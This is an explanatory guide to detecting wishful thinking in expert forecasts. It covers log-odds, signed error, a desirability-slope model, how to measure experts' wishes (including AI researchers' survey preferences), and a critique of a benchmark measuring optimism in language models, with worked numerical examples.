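# How to detect wishful thinking in expert forecasts

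## What wishful thinking in a forecast is, and what would reveal it

Wishful thinking, which psychologists also call desirability bias, is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it to happen. Dread has the opposite effect and makes a feared outcome seem less likely. People readily suspect wishful thinking when an expert's forecast looks too optimistic, as when an economist who predicts growth supports the governing party, or an engineer who promises a working reactor within the decade has spent a career on reactors. They may be right, but they need evidence that the wish raised the expert's estimate, not just that the expert had the wish and made the forecast.

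An expert who gives 60% to an outcome she hopes for is making a wishful forecast if, with the same evidence and nothing at stake, she would have given it less. Neither hoping for the outcome nor giving it too high a probability is enough to make a forecast wishful. For this reason, Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in their review *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, excluded studies that merely found people hopeful and kept only those that varied how desirable the outcome was.

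They also kept only outcomes that the forecaster could not influence. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so her wish improves her chances, and her forecast should reflect that. Experts often have some influence over what they forecast too. The head of a laboratory can influence her own laboratory's results, while a colleague at another institution mostly cannot, so a high forecast from the colleague is easier to interpret.

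### Near relatives

People usually predict the outcome they want, but this is weak evidence that the wish shaped the prediction. In a survey on the 1932 US presidential election that Krizan and Windschitl cite, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Wishes may have produced some of this agreement. But a voter who has heard mostly good things about a candidate will both like him more and rate his chances higher, without the first causing the second. Expectations can also shape preferences, as when people come to favour whoever seems to be winning (the bandwagon effect). Professional investment managers show the same link between preference and expectation, so expertise does not remove it.

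In *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl (2009) think it is very difficult for an analyst to control for what people know, because the content of the knowledge matters as well as the amount. Two oncologists may have read equally many papers on a new drug, but if one of them happened to read the encouraging trials, those trials will give her both more hope for the drug and more confidence in it.

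General optimism is an expectation that things will go well across the board. *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be*, a study of expectations and well-being, distinguishes it from unrealistic optimism, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of good events and underestimate that of bad ones. *Optimism, Agency, and Success* illustrates unrealistic optimism with the stock example of a driver who underestimates the chance of ever being in a car accident. The driver may be thinking wishfully, since nobody wants an accident, or may just not know how common accidents are. General optimism and wishful thinking are easiest to tell apart in a person with unusual wishes. A short seller, for example, makes money when share prices fall, so wishful thinking would lower her forecast of prices, while general optimism would raise it.

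*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes the planning fallacy as people's confidence that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. The researchers asked 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average, not counting four who had still not submitted two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished in the time they had predicted. Although the students presumably all wanted to finish early, further studies in the same paper suggest that this wish is not the main cause of such optimism. People who thought aloud while predicting talked about the steps ahead and seldom about past delays. When the researchers instructed participants to connect past experience with the current prediction,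 the optimism disappeared, although participants presumably still wanted to finish early. Buehler and colleagues do suspect that people explain away past delays partly because they dislike what those delays imply, so the wish may still play a smaller part.

Overconfidence is too much certainty about any outcome, whether welcome or not. For example, people overestimate how likely they are to have answered a general-knowledge question correctly. An expert who is 95% sure of each of a series of disasters, when only 70% of them happen, is overconfident but not wishful. Some economists think the two are connected. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2013) argues that wishful thinking leads to overconfidence because success is desirable. In *Can wishful thinking explain evidence for overconfidence?*, Gneezy, Hoffman and colleagues report an experiment on that question. Even if the two share a cause,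 a test has to measure them separately, because being too sure of a dreaded outcome is evidence of overconfidence but against wishful thinking.

### Probabilities, log-odds and signed error

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that an event happens. It differs from a yes-or-no prediction, though one ought to follow from the other. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, mention that many oil exploration experts predicted that a well would succeed while giving it less than a 30% chance. Someone who collected only their yes-or-no answers would have concluded that they thought success more likely than not. The tests that follow therefore use probabilities.

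Moving a forecast from 1% to 2% doubles the chance of the event, while moving it from 50% to 51% hardly changes it, even though both are shifts of one percentage point. Log-odds put such shifts on a common scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An 80% forecast has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and log-odds of about 1.39. A 20% forecast has log-odds of about −1.39, and a 50% forecast has log-odds of zero. On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about 0.70 and the step from 50% to 51% is about 0.04. An expert who started at 50% would have to go up to about 67% to move as far as one who went from 1% to 2%. Forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, so an analyst must decide how to handle them before starting.

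Signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose an expert gives 80% to each of ten events and six of them occur. Her error is −0.2 on each of the six and +0.8 on each of the other four. The average is (6 × −0.2 + 4 × 0.8)/10 = +0.2, so her forecasts were 20 percentage points too high on average. Without the signs, the average would be 0.44, which mixes the lean in her forecasts with the ordinary uncertainty of events and doesn't show whether they were too high or too low.

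The thesis students' forecasts show why it is useful to keep the sign of an error, which records whether a forecast was too early or too late. Their best estimates were 21.6 days too early on average, and the average error was 22.6 days when Buehler and colleagues ignored direction. These figures are close because almost all of the error was in the same direction. The researchers also asked the students for a date assuming everything went as badly as it could. Those estimates were no more accurate (23.2 days off, ignoring direction), but the average signed error fell to 6.9 days because early and late misses largely cancelled out.

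A positive signed error on welcome events can come from a habit of giving high numbers to everything, so it isn't enough alone to show wishful thinking. If the same expert's forecasts of dreaded events are also 20 points too high, her hopes are a poor explanation.

### A model of the forecast

One equation keeps these influences apart:

log-odds of the forecast = how likely the event really looks + the expert's overall level + slope × desirability rating + noise

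"How likely the event really looks" means the log-odds the expert would reach from her evidence if she did not care about the outcome and had no habit of forecasting too high or too low. This can differ from the truth about the event because good evidence can mislead. Nobody can observe it directly, so the analyst substitutes a reference probability, which is an outside estimate such as a panel average, a market price or a base rate (how often events of that kind have occurred in the past). The conclusions can be no more reliable than that estimate.

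The overall level is an expert's tendency to give higher or lower probabilities than others do, whether or not the outcome is welcome. Krizan and Windschitl note that the way people use a probability scale can raise their estimates for any event.

The desirability rating measures how much an expert wants an outcome, from negative (strongly dreaded) through zero (indifferent) to positive (strongly welcomed). The desirability slope, or slope for short, is how much the forecast rises in log-odds for each step up in that rating. Every test of wishful thinking tries to estimate this slope. A slope of zero means that wishes don't affect the forecast. The slope can also be negative, because people sometimes lower their expectations to brace for disappointment or keep quiet about their hopes for fear of jinxing them. Noise is everything else that moves a forecast on a given day, including rounding.

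Suppose the evidence points to 40%, which is −0.41 in log-odds, and the expert has an overall level of +0.2 and a slope of 0.3. Leaving noise aside, if she rates the outcome +2, the wish adds 0.6 and she states about 60%. If she is indifferent she states 45%, and if she rates it −2 she states 31%. The wish accounts for the 15 points between 45% and 60%. The other 5 points above what the evidence supports come from her overall level, which would add a similar amount to her forecast of an earthquake.

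The slope term has a pedigree in economics. In Mayraz's model, a person starts from the probabilities she would hold if indifferent and multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world by e^(ψ × payoff), the payoff being what she gains in that state and ψ (the Greek letter psi) a constant that characterises her. Take the state in which the event happens and the state in which it does not, divide one by the other, take logarithms, and the result is

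log-odds believed = log-odds if indifferent + ψ × (payoff if it happens − payoff if it does not)

Here ψ is the slope and the payoff difference is the desirability rating. The rating should measure how much the expert prefers the outcome to its absence, because an expert who would be equally happy either way has nothing to be wishful about. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2022) derives the same exponential weighting from a different mechanism, in which the wishful thinker chooses beliefs by weighing the pleasure of anticipating a good result against a psychological cost of departing from the evidence. In Mayraz's account, desires influence her judgement without her choosing or noticing it. The test does not depend on which account is right.

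The wish adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so it moves middling probabilities much more than extreme ones. Adding the same 0.6 takes a forecast from 50% to 65%, but from 2% to only 3.6%. The wish therefore shifts a forecast less when the evidence is strong, as Mayraz (2008) points out in *Priors and Desires*. The linear relation between payoff and log-odds is an assumption, though. Under weaker conditions he can derive only that forecasts rise with payoffs, and equal steps in payoff need not have equal effects. The step from "mildly welcome" to "welcome" might matter more than the next one up.

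The equation has no term for overconfidence, which stretches log-odds away from zero, whereas wishful thinking shifts them toward the outcome the expert wants. Doubling the log-odds, for example, turns 70% into about 84% and 30% into about 16%. If the outcomes an expert welcomes also happen to be the likely ones, overconfidence raises her forecasts of welcome outcomes and lowers those of dreaded ones, and a careless analyst will report a slope for wishful thinking where there is none.

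### Why one forecast is never enough

Someone who sees only the 60% forecast cannot tell how the expert reached it. She may have evidence that supports 60% and no bias. She may have evidence for 45% and a wish that adds 15 points. Or she may have evidence for 45%, little or no wish, and a habit of forecasting too high. Mayraz's equations have the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, but with the wish in place of a piece of evidence. An expert with a strong hope can therefore give the same forecast as an expert with favourable private data.

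The outcome cannot show whether a single 60% forecast was wishful, because the forecast is compatible with the event happening and with its not happening. Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017), in *What is unrealistic optimism?*, say of optimistic beliefs in general that establishing falsity in a single case is "difficult and sometimes impossible". Even if we knew that the right probability was 45%, the excess could still come from a general tendency to forecast too high, or from noise. Asking the expert would help little if, as Mayraz supposes, people do not notice how their interests affect their judgement.

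An analyst can detect the slope when desirability ratings vary and other things stay the same. One way is to take one expert and many outcomes, some welcome and some dreaded, and check whether her forecasts rise relative to the reference probabilities as her ratings rise. Her overall level is the same throughout, so it drops out of the comparison. Another way is to compare forecasts of one outcome from several experts who feel differently about it. The event is then the same for all of them, although their evidence and overall levels may differ. With enough resolved forecasts, the analyst can use what happened in place of the reference probability and check whether signed errors are higher for welcome outcomes than for dreaded ones.

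In all three comparisons, the experts already had their wishes, so something else, such as a choice of career or a reason to shade the published number, could explain both the wish and the forecast. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning the wish. Mayraz randomly made some students "farmers", who earned more if the price of wheat rose, and others "bakers", who earned more if it fell. Both groups saw the same price charts, and the farmers forecast higher prices. But when Lahav and Santo (2022) gave people similar stakes in wheat in *Wishful betting*, they found that people bet more on the prices they wanted but found no wishful thinking in their beliefs.

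## Measuring what the expert wants

To estimate a desirability slope, an analyst needs a numerical measure of how much each expert wants the outcome, from a source other than the forecast. The analyst can ask the expert or infer this from what she stands to gain, which party she supports or what she campaigns for.

### Asking for a rating

A usable question looks like this:

> Would you prefer a future in which [outcome] happens by [date] or one in which it does not, setting aside how likely each is? Answer from −3 (strongly prefer that it does not happen) through 0 (no preference) to +3 (strongly prefer that it happens).

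The question asks for a preference between two futures rather than how the expert would feel on hearing the news, because surprise makes good news feel better and bad news feel worse. An expert who thinks a cure is unlikely may report more joy at it than a colleague who expects it, even if they want it equally, in which case her rating would partly reflect her forecast.

The scale also needs a negative half, for events the expert hopes won't happen. Stavrova (2019), in *Social Perception of Forecasters*, asked 198 online participants how much they wanted each of 28 events to happen, from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("a lot"). That was suitable for her study, but a person who dreads an event and a person who doesn't care about it can both answer 1. Wishful thinking should make the first person forecast a lower probability and have no effect on the second person's forecast, so a test has to tell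 the two apart.

Asking experts how worried they are does not work either. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. They point out that a scenario can seem concerning because it would be disastrous or because it is likely. Even unbiased experts would therefore give higher probabilities to the scenarios that concern them more. An analyst who used concern to measure how much experts dread a scenario would find that they give higher probabilities to what they dread, and could miss real wishful thinking.

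Even a well-worded rating contains error. Experts may give the answer that makes them look good, and two experts who want an outcome equally may rate it +3 and +1. Random error in the ratings shrinks the estimated slope toward zero. If only 60% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences in what experts want, a true slope of 0.3 will be estimated at about 0.18, so a small slope from a carelessly written questionnaire is weak evidence that wishes don't matter. Asking the same experts twice, a few weeks apart, gives a rough estimate of the error.

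### Money, careers, party records and advocacy

An expert's financial stakes are a useful but incomplete measure of what she wants. A shareholding has a size and a date, and she can't adjust it to look good in a questionnaire. Mayraz's model uses the difference in payoff as the desirability rating. But an analyst rarely sees all of an expert's stakes, and one who owns shares in a chipmaker may have bet against the industry elsewhere. The same sum also matters more to some experts than to others, as $50,000 does to a doctoral student compared with a company founder. Financial stakes also leave out everything an expert cares about besides money.

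Career stakes are easier to discover but harder to interpret, because an expert's employer doesn't reliably show what the expert hopes will happen. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* reports that 73% of AI experts, against 23% of US adults, thought AI would be good for jobs, and adds "but they would say that, wouldn't they?" The joke relies on the assumption that people who work on AI want it to look good, but some of them are frightened of it. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 leading researchers at frontier laboratories and universities named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic quit, warning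 about the rush towards superintelligence. An analyst who inferred from the employer that this researcher hoped for rapid progress would probably have recorded the opposite of what the researcher wanted.

Party registrations and political donations leave dated records, which are often public in the United States. They can indicate which outcome an expert wants when the parties' supporters hope for opposite results, as in an election. Registration doesn't show how strongly someone supports a party, and some voters register with the locally dominant party just to vote in its primary. A donation shows more commitment, although some donors give to both sides to gain access to politicians. Neither record reveals much about what an expert wants on a question that doesn't divide the parties.

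An expert's public advocacy shows what she wants people to do, but she may want it because of her forecast. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in which unchecked AI progress ends in humanity's destruction. A year later, according to Semafor's *View*, it proposed that the United States and China agree to temporarily pause frontier AI research. People who expect a disaster have good reason to campaign against it, whatever they hoped for beforehand. Supporting a pause also doesn't mean disliking the technology. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, arguing that people have to avoid the risks if they want the growth and abundance.

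### Reading the wish off the forecast

The forecast itself is the worst measure of what an expert wants, because using it makes the argument circular. If an expert gives 80% to human-level AI within ten years, and an analyst infers from this that she wants it and then uses that desire to explain the 80%, no forecast could count against the explanation. Suppose twenty experts are all indifferent to the outcome, and their forecasts differ only because they have read different evidence. If the analyst labels those above 50% "hopeful" and those below it "fearful", the hopeful group will always have the higher forecasts, even though hope did not affect their forecasts.

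People readily infer what an expert wants from what he predicts, as Stavrova found in three experiments. In the first, 296 psychology students in the Netherlands read about an invented legal expert, Paul van den Bos. Some read that he expected a new surveillance law to survive a referendum and enter into force, others that he expected voters to reject it. The students then judged, on nine-point scales, whether he supported the law, wanted it to enter into force and would vote for it. Their ratings averaged 5.76 when he expected the law to enter into force and 3.64 when he did not. They also placed him further to the political right when he expected it to enter into force. Only his forecast differed, so an analyst who used these ratings to measure his wishes would find a desirability slope even though he was invented and had no wishes.

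The second experiment used 28 predictions by different people, such as that scientists would soon find a cure for cancer. On average, participants thought that people who expected an event wanted it 0.93 points more than people who did not expect it. The effect was strongest for outcomes that some people want and others don't, such as election results, and weakest for outcomes that nearly everyone wants or nearly everyone dreads.

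There is some basis for inferring people's wishes from their forecasts. Participants also gave their own wishes and expectations for the 28 events, and the correlation between the two averaged 0.29, ranging from −0.17 to 0.72. For events with a higher correlation, participants were more inclined to infer other people's wishes from their forecasts. A forecast can therefore be weak evidence of a wish, but an analyst who uses it that way in a test for wishful thinking assumes the link that the test is meant to detect.

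Stating what one wants only partly prevents others from judging that desire by one's forecast. In the third experiment, 192 people read about Jack, who supports a political party and approves of its programme. They rated his desire for the party to win at 7.99 out of 9 when he thought its chances were very good and 7.16 when he thought they were very slim.

Observers could easily misread what Kokotajlo wants from his forecast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as expecting a 2027 intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, and adding "I am scared, sad, and angry." Someone who inferred his wishes from his forecast would rate his desire for the event as positive, but his stated feelings justify a strongly negative rating. If he means what he said, any wishful thinking should have pushed his forecast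 later and can't explain why it is so early.

Assistants who read interviews and score how enthusiastic each expert sounds can make a milder version of the same mistake if they see the expert's forecasts. The analyst should remove the forecasts from the transcripts first.

### When the forecast shapes the wish

An analyst can measure an expert's wishes correctly and still misinterpret them, because people sometimes come to like what they expect. An expert who has concluded that machines will take over her work may look for reasons to welcome this, or take a job at a company that builds the machines. This reverse influence produces the same correlation between wishes and forecasts as wishful thinking does.

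Suppose two experts are indifferent to an outcome, and the evidence leads one to forecast 80% and the other 20%. A year later their forecasts are unchanged, but the first now wants the outcome and rates it +1, while the second now hopes it won't happen and rates it −1. Their forecasts differ by 2.77 in log-odds and their ratings by two steps, so the analyst calculates a slope of about 1.39 log-odds per rating step, although neither wish affected a forecast.

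Forecasting may change preferences in other ways. The psychologist Mellers reports that people who spent two years predicting US domestic events in a tournament had less polarized policy preferences than people who did not forecast. This is a reason to be wary of preference ratings collected after a long forecasting exercise, although it does not show that the forecasters came to like what they expected.

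The easiest safeguard is to ask for the rating before the forecast, so that the expert can't adjust her stated wish to match her forecast. Asking in a separate session some weeks earlier is better still, because a rating question immediately before the forecast may remind her of her hopes and strengthen their effect, or prompt her to correct for them.

Neither arrangement helps if the expert has privately expected the outcome for years. Here stakes fixed long ago are useful, because a forecast made in 2026 cannot have caused an employee to receive shares in 2015. But an earlier forecast might have led her to those shares, if she joined the company because she already expected AI to succeed. The best stakes are therefore ones she did not choose, such as inherited shares or the roles Mayraz randomly assigned to his students.

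The analyst should also ask why the expert wants the outcome. An answer like "It's coming anyway, so we may as well get on with it" suggests that her forecast influenced her desire, whereas "my brother has a disease that it might cure" does not. People can be wrong about their own reasons, so her answer is only a clue. It also reveals which consequences she had in mind when she gave the rating.

### Why AI progress needs more than one rating

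An expert may very much want AI that discovers medicines and dread AI that nobody can control. If she has to give AI progress a single rating, she may answer 0, the same as a colleague who doesn't care either way. Yet her wishes could raise her forecast of new drugs and lower her forecast of a catastrophe, while the colleague's forecasts would be unaffected. She might also answer +3 instead of 0 if she happened to be thinking about medicine.

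Such mixed feelings are probably common among AI researchers. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey by Grace and colleagues, said of the 2023 answers that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". Those answers were probabilities of good and bad outcomes rather than feelings, but someone who takes both outcomes seriously has reason to feel torn.

The 2023 survey did include a question that came closer to measuring what experts wanted. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of global AI progress over the following five years would make respondents feel "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Of those who answered, 38.4% chose faster progress (22.8% somewhat faster, 15.6% much faster), 34.7% chose slower (29.9% somewhat slower, 4.8% much slower) and 26.9% chose the current speed.

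AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next round, which researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 34% preferred faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. (These shares add up to 97%, a gap too large to come from rounding alone.) The proportion choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which the survey draws its sample.

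Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller, more recent poll with a different question, conducted by the news site Cybernews among 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

The preferred-rate question is a flawed measure of desirability because researchers disagree about how fast progress currently is. High-level machine intelligence is the survey's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If two researchers would both like it to arrive in 2045, the one who expects it in 2030 may ask for slower progress and the one who expects it in 2070 may ask for faster progress. Early forecasts would then correlate with a preference for slower progress, which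 could hide wishful thinking among people who want an early arrival. The question also covers only humanity's future and leaves out what the researcher wants for herself.

Three separate ratings, each on the scale from −3 to +3, would avoid these problems:

- **The event:** high-level machine intelligence exists by 2100, compared with its not existing by then.
- **Its speed:** assuming that it will exist by 2100, it arrives by 2035, compared with its arriving after 2060.
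- **Personal consequences:** the same two dates, but considering only your own income, work, health and reputation.

Fixed dates ensure that everyone rates the same thing. The personal rating can differ sharply from the other two. A seriously ill researcher may hope for rapid progress for her own sake while believing that slower progress would be safer for the world. If someone has published a scenario for a particular year, her reputation improves if it comes true, even if she dreads it.

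Each rating then gets its own slope in the equation for the forecast. The speed and personal ratings matter most for a forecast of arrival by 2035, while the event rating matters most for a forecast of whether such machines will exist at all this century. The analyst should name the main rating before looking at the forecasts, because if each slope has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck and the three are independent, the chance that at least one will is about 14%.

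## Comparing one expert's forecasts of welcome and dreaded outcomes

Once an analyst knows what an expert wants, she can look for wishful thinking in that expert's forecasts alone. One quick check is to ask for both the chance that an event happens and the chance that it does not. The answers to these complementary questions should add up to 100%, but a higher total does not show which answer is inflated. If an expert who wants a drug approved gives it a 70% chance of approval and a 40% chance of rejection, either number could be too high.

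### Complementary questions

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, put complementary questions to 16 language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, from eight developers. They wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work, business, health habits and public policy. In one of them, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the student passes and, separately, for the probability that the student does not. They repeated each question at least five times and scored each pair of answers with a formula they call Skew:

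Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

They read a positive score as optimism and a negative score as pessimism. By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 (Google's Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash). The two pessimistic models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

Without the brackets, the formula is P(success) + P(failure) − 100. It treats the two answers alike, so the score can show that they are inconsistent but not which outcome the model overestimates. Suppose the student really has a 60% chance of passing. A model that answers 70% for passing and 40% for failing has overestimated success, and one that answers 60% for passing and 50% for failing has overestimated failure, but both score +10.

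In Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. These add up to 85%, 15 points short of 100%, so the pair scores −15, which counts as pessimistic. Yet if the 70% is right, the true chance of failure is 30%, twice the model's estimate, and most people would call that estimate optimistic.

The paper gives the average answers of six models from a smaller set of runs. The last column of this table combines each model's two answers into one chance of success by averaging P(success) with 100 − P(failure).

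| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Haiku counts as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic, but each model's two answers, when combined, imply a 47% chance of success. Haiku has a positive score only because it gave high probabilities of failure. GPT-5.4 also counts as optimistic, although on average it gave failure a slightly higher probability than success. Cho and Koshiyama attribute GPT-5.4-mini's positive score to the model inflating both answers, not to optimism, but they still count it among the 14 optimistic models. The combined chance doesn't measure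 optimism either, because the students are invented and there is no known pass rate to compare it with.

The same ambiguity affects their finding about training. They compared eleven models before and after the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training made Meta's Llama models more optimistic. The score of the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, rose from −33.7 to +7.3, which means its two answers added up to about 66 before the training and about 107 after it. The model became much more consistent, but the scores don't show whether it also became more hopeful.

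In a side experiment, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they would recommend each of two options, such as approving a plan for bike lanes and postponing it for further study. Six models had negative scores, which the researchers interpret as caution. But Llama 3.3-70B's score of −69.6 means that its two ratings added up to only about 30 out of 100. It gave low ratings to both options, and a low rating for postponing a plan doesn't suggest caution.

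In the control scenarios, which stated the probability (for example, an acceptance rate of 25%), the models repeated it correctly and the average score was zero. This shows that the models can subtract from 100, but not why their answers don't add up to 100 when they have to estimate.

The equation for a forecast explains why no formula of this kind could work. Let E be the log-odds that the evidence supports, L a habit of giving high numbers to whatever the question asks about, and W the wish's contribution, which is the desirability slope times the desirability rating. An expert who prefers one future to another by a given amount disprefers the other by the same amount, so W changes sign when the question is reversed:

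log-odds of "it happens" = E + L + W

log-odds of "it does not happen" = −E + L − W

The sum of the two is 2L because the wish cancels out. Inconsistent answers therefore reveal L, the expert's habit of giving high or low numbers, and not wishful thinking. Half the difference between the two is E + W, the effect of the evidence plus the effect of the wish. The analyst can't separate these effects without an outside estimate of what the evidence supports.

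An expert who gives a welcome outcome a 90% chance and its opposite a 10% chance is consistent, but she may still be wishful. Her evidence may support 90%. Or it may support only 75%, which is 1.10 in log-odds, and her wish may add another 1.10 to bring her forecast to 90%. In both cases, she would give the opposite outcome a 10% chance.

Complementary questions are still useful for correcting a habit of giving high numbers. If an expert gives a 65% chance that an event will happen and a 45% chance that it won't, the log-odds are 0.62 and −0.20. Half their sum is 0.21, which estimates the habit, and half their difference is 0.41, which gives a corrected forecast of 60%. The analyst should ask the two questions weeks apart, because an expert who remembers her first answer will just subtract it from 100.

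Researchers need an outside standard to find the direction of a bias. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong* describes studies in which researchers asked online participants about failures in more than 30 areas of life, from crime and pollution to relationship breakups and returned products. The researchers sometimes asked how often things fail and sometimes how often they succeed, so that they would not mistake general misjudgement for a bias about failure. But they had to compare the answers with official statistics to learn that people underestimate failure. People may underestimate it because they dislike thinking about it or because they seldom hear about it.

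### The main test

A better test compares an expert's forecasts of different events, some of which she welcomes and some of which she dreads. It has four steps:

1. Ask the expert to rate a set of possible outcomes. Keep some that she welcomes, some that she dreads and a few that leave her indifferent.
2. Find a reference probability for each outcome, as of the day she made her forecast. If this is a panel average, leave her own forecast out of it. In a panel of five, including it would shrink every difference between her and the panel by a fifth.
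3. Convert her forecast and the reference probability to log-odds, and subtract the reference from the forecast. The result is her deviation on that outcome.
4. Average her deviations on the welcome outcomes and on the dreaded ones, and compare the two averages.

Suppose two medical researchers, A and B, forecast what a drug regulator will do by the end of 2027. Both hope it will approve a dementia drug and a tuberculosis vaccine, and dread that it will withdraw a heart drug and an asthma drug their patients rely on. The four outcomes are fairly similar in kind and difficulty because they are all decisions by one regulator with the same deadline.

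| Outcome | Reference | A's forecast | A's deviation | B's forecast | B's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves dementia drug (welcome) | 40% | 60% | +0.81 | 60% | +0.81 |
| Approves tuberculosis vaccine (welcome) | 20% | 35% | +0.77 | 35% | +0.77 |
| Withdraws heart drug (dreaded) | 15% | 27% | +0.74 | 7% | −0.85 |
| Withdraws asthma drug (dreaded) | 20% | 35% | +0.77 | 10% | −0.81 |

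In the first row, 40% is −0.41 in log-odds and 60% is +0.41, so the deviation is 0.81 after rounding. A and B give identical forecasts of the welcome outcomes, so an analyst who asked only about those outcomes would think A and B equally hopeful.

A's deviations average +0.79 on welcome outcomes and +0.75 on dreaded ones. B's average +0.79 and −0.83. If the welcome and dreaded ratings are equally strong, the wish adds some amount to the first average and takes the same amount from the second, while the overall level adds equally to both. Half the sum of the two averages is therefore the overall level, and half their difference is the tilt toward welcome outcomes:

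- **A:** overall level (0.79 + 0.75)/2 = 0.77, tilt (0.79 − 0.75)/2 = 0.02
- **B:** overall level (0.79 − 0.83)/2 = −0.02, tilt (0.79 + 0.83)/2 = 0.81

A expects more of everything, including the decisions she dreads, so her hopes don't explain her high forecasts. Only B's forecasts fit wishful thinking.

The analyst can learn more about A by asking a complementary question, such as the chance that the regulator does not approve the dementia drug. She should say 40% if she really expects the regulator to be busy, but she will say about 76% if she gives high numbers to whatever she is asked.

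The tilt depends on how strongly the expert feels, so the analyst converts it to a desirability slope before comparing experts. The slope is the difference between the two average deviations divided by the difference between the two average ratings. If B rated the four outcomes +3, +2, −3 and −2, her ratings average +2.5 for the welcome outcomes and −2.5 for the dreaded ones, and her slope is 1.62/5, or about 0.32 in log-odds per rating step. With that slope, she would give about 73% to an outcome that has a 50% chance on the evidence and that she rates as highly as the scale allows. The formula also works when the welcome and dreaded ratings are not equally strong, but half the sum of the average deviations then no longer gives the overall level.

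With only four questions, the analyst can detect only a very large tilt. If each deviation varies by about 0.5 for reasons unrelated to the wish, the tilt from two welcome and two dreaded outcomes has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.25. B's tilt is more than three times that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a tilt of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst would need about 25 outcomes of each kind. She would need more if the outcomes depended on one another, as they would if several forecasts were about the same trial.

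### Choosing the outcomes

The welcome and dreaded outcomes should have about the same reference probability on average, because otherwise overconfidence can look like wishful thinking. If the reference probability is 70% for the welcome outcome and 30% for the dreaded one, an expert who doesn't think wishfully but doubles all her log-odds gets a tilt of 0.85, slightly more than B's. If both reference probabilities were 30%, her tilt would be zero. Overconfidence can't explain B's forecasts, because it would have pushed 40% and 20% further below 50%, and B raised them.

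Excessive caution has the opposite effect. An expert who halves her log-odds lowers a 70% forecast of a welcome outcome to 60% and raises a 10% forecast of a dreaded one to 25%. Her tilt is −0.76, so she seems pessimistic when she is only reluctant to give extreme numbers.

The analyst should also choose outcomes so that no single belief could explain the pattern in the forecasts. If B thinks that the regulator has become lenient, for example, she will raise her forecasts of approvals and lower her forecasts of withdrawals, whatever she wants. To distinguish this belief from wishful thinking, the analyst can add an approval that B dreads and a withdrawal that she welcomes. Suppose the regulator is considering an addictive painkiller, with a reference of 30% for its approval, and reviewing a slimming pill that B thinks dangerous, with a reference of 20% for its withdrawal. If B thinks the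 regulator is lenient, and this moves her forecasts as much as before, she will give about 49% for the painkiller's approval and about 10% for the slimming pill's withdrawal. If she is wishful, she will give about 16% and 36%.

### Why people expect what they like without being biased

If experts rate desirable developments as more likely, that doesn't show that their wishes shaped their forecasts, because those developments may really be more likely. Many claims of wishful thinking nevertheless rest on a simple correlation between experts' ratings of desirability and likelihood.

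Suppose an expert forecasts three welcome events at 60%, 70% and 80% and three dreaded ones at 5%, 10% and 20%, and the evidence supports exactly these probabilities. If she rates each welcome event +2 and each dreaded one −2, the correlation between her ratings and forecasts is 0.97, but her deviations are all zero, and so is her slope.

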